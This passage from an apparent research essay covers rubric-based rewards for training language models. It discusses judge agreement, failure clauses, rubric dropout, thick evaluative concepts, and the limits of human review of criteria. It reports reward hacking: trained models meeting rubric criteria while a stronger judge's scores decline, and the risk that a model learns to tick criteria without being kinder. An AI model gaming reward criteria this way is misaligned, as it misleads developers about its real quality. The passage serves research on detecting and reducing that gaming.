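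The long answer would still score 1.0, because it meets every criterion. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group, such as "fails if the advice could cause further damage", which would lower the long answer's score to 0.3. A person or a model still has to write the clause, but it can be much broader than a criterion about wet laptops.

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes this gap partly to the untrained model's conservative answers. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none.

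When two judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so a judge without a rubric isn't a reliable measure of quality either.

### Slowing the decline

Longer training makes the problem worse. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge than the one used in training scored a medical model every 20 steps. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising, to 72%. A constant bias in either judge couldn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, but a bias that changed with the model's answers could.

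Yang and colleagues remove a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one criterion being rewarded every time. Removing about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. It had little effect on the best score reached during training, so stopping training at the right moment might work as well.

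A developer could locate the peak in the panel's score without a stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the rubric. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that peak.

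Other methods change the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model during training, and turns the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects before training starts. If a method learns from the model's own answers, the rubric's author doesn't have to predict the bad advice about the wet laptop, as long as the advice appears in an answer and whoever compares the answers recognises it as bad.

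### Do judges agree on what a criterion means?

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, the better judges agreed with experts on individual criteria at a κ of about 0.60, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. By this measure, those judges were as good as another expert, but the experts often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

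Agreement can be much lower. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a κ of only 0.30 between a panel of judges and the majority of three experts on which of two answers was better. On individual criteria, the judges were stricter than the experts, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Qwen had been too generous compared with stronger models. A developer therefore can't correct for all judges by making every rubric a little stricter or more lenient.

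Some disagreements between graders come from gaps in the rubric. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai law exam answer that three examiners and three language models all noticed was missing a citation. One examiner graded it strictly, the other two put it in a high band, and the models put it in the middle. The marking rules didn't cover an answer of this kind, so all three readings were consistent with them.

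Clearer wording can lead judges to a shared reading of a rubric that still differs from the one people use. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric that caused the most disagreement among five judges. In one of their three test sets, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ. It did not bring them closer to human annotators. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that different kinds of judge make mistakes in the same places, so a larger panel won't necessarily catch an error.

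Judges can respond too much to wording and too little to meaning. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites earlier findings that small changes to a prompt can alter a verdict without changing the prompt's meaning. Some of this is noise, since a judge can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt (*JudgeSense*, 2026). In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the researchers reversed the meaning of criteria but kept the answers the same, so every verdict should have reversed. Only 16.8% reversed for answers from one language model and 32.2% for answers from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so a few may be faulty, but these are unlikely to explain most of the failures. For many of these pairs, the judge's verdict evidently depended on something other than the criterion.

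### Words that describe and evaluate

The criterion "is kind" describes how an answer treats the reader and also counts in the answer's favour. Philosophers use the term "thick", associated with Bernard Williams, for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "kind", "fair" and "cruel". Thin words, such as "good", evaluate but describe very little.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture the meaning of thick concepts. Someone's preference for one answer over another doesn't show whether they found it kinder, fairer or just shorter. A rubric improves on comparisons by naming the reason. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that evaluative judgements don't reduce to observable features, and that treating evaluative concepts as features risks oversimplifying them.

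How serious this is depends on whether a thick concept can be divided into a description and an attitude. Some philosophers, including Simon Blackburn, have thought it can. If so, "kind" would fit the formula w·φ well, because the judge would supply the description, φ, and the designer would express approval through the weight, w. John McDowell argued that the division fails, because someone who doesn't understand why people value kindness couldn't work out which new cases count as kind. An apology can be kind to someone who has just lost a parent and irritating to someone who has asked how to spell a word, and a description of the apology alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

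If McDowell is right, the judge's verdict already contains a value judgement. A designer who disagrees with the judge about what kindness requires can't fix this by changing the weight, which only controls how much the verdict counts. Similarly, two people might give fairness the same weight when a chatbot advises on dividing an inheritance, but one thinks fairness means equal shares and the other thinks it means shares according to need. The judge has to choose between these meanings, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which one it chose.

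Replacing "kind" with items that are easier to check, such as "contains an apology" and "acknowledges the user's feelings", would lead more people to agree on the verdicts, but a model could learn to meet both criteria in every answer without being any kinder.

Language models make it more practical to keep evaluative words such as "judgmental" in the criteria. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) argues that machines' lack of moral concepts was a decisive obstacle until language models became fluent with them. Mu and colleagues' results also don't suggest that evaluative words are always harder to judge. Their largest judge model was right 91.2% of the time about judgmental language and 88.8% of the time about the plainer question of whether a refusal contained additional content. It scored 99.2% on insulting language, but insults were probably so rare in the test answers that always answering "no"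 would have scored nearly as well.

These figures cover fairly clear cases, and training pushes a model towards any answer the judge calls kind, whatever the judge's reason. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an agent must share a person's concepts before it can share their values, and they propose inferring both together. A modest version for a rubric would keep the word "kind", add examples of disputed cases with the rubric writer's verdicts, and have a person review the cases where judges disagree.

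### What a reader can and can't catch

The strongest argument for written criteria is that people can read, dispute and change them, which they could not do with the 4,096 unnamed features of a reward model. *RUBAS* (2026) compared generated safety rubrics with versions revised by people and found that the revised ones were generally stricter, which suggests that the revisions mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague.

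A careful reader can find flaws in plain-language criteria, as an example published by Gunjal and colleagues shows. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. That word doesn't exist, and the questioner probably meant "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol, but the generated rubric has seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work. An answer that pointed out that the term doesn't exist could lose the points for that criterion.

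Gunjal and colleagues' examples of "pitfall" criteria, which are meant to discourage mistakes, are also worded inconsistently. The one for boric acid describes avoiding a mistake, while a medical one describes making one, so a rule that gives both weights the same sign must reward the wrong behaviour in one of them. In a separate test, the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to anticipate the most important mistakes, but the inconsistent wording could also contribute.

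A reader can correct faults like these in minutes, but the medical dataset alone contains about 155,000 criteria, so no one will ever read most of them. Reading a rubric is also much less helpful for noticing what it omits. The model that lost to the untrained one in 78.4% of comparisons had been trained with rubrics that consisted mostly of reasonable requests for relevant facts. A long list of sensible criteria can seem complete, although none of these studies tested whether readers overestimate how complete a rubric is. To find what was missing, the researchers had to compare the answers without the rubric.
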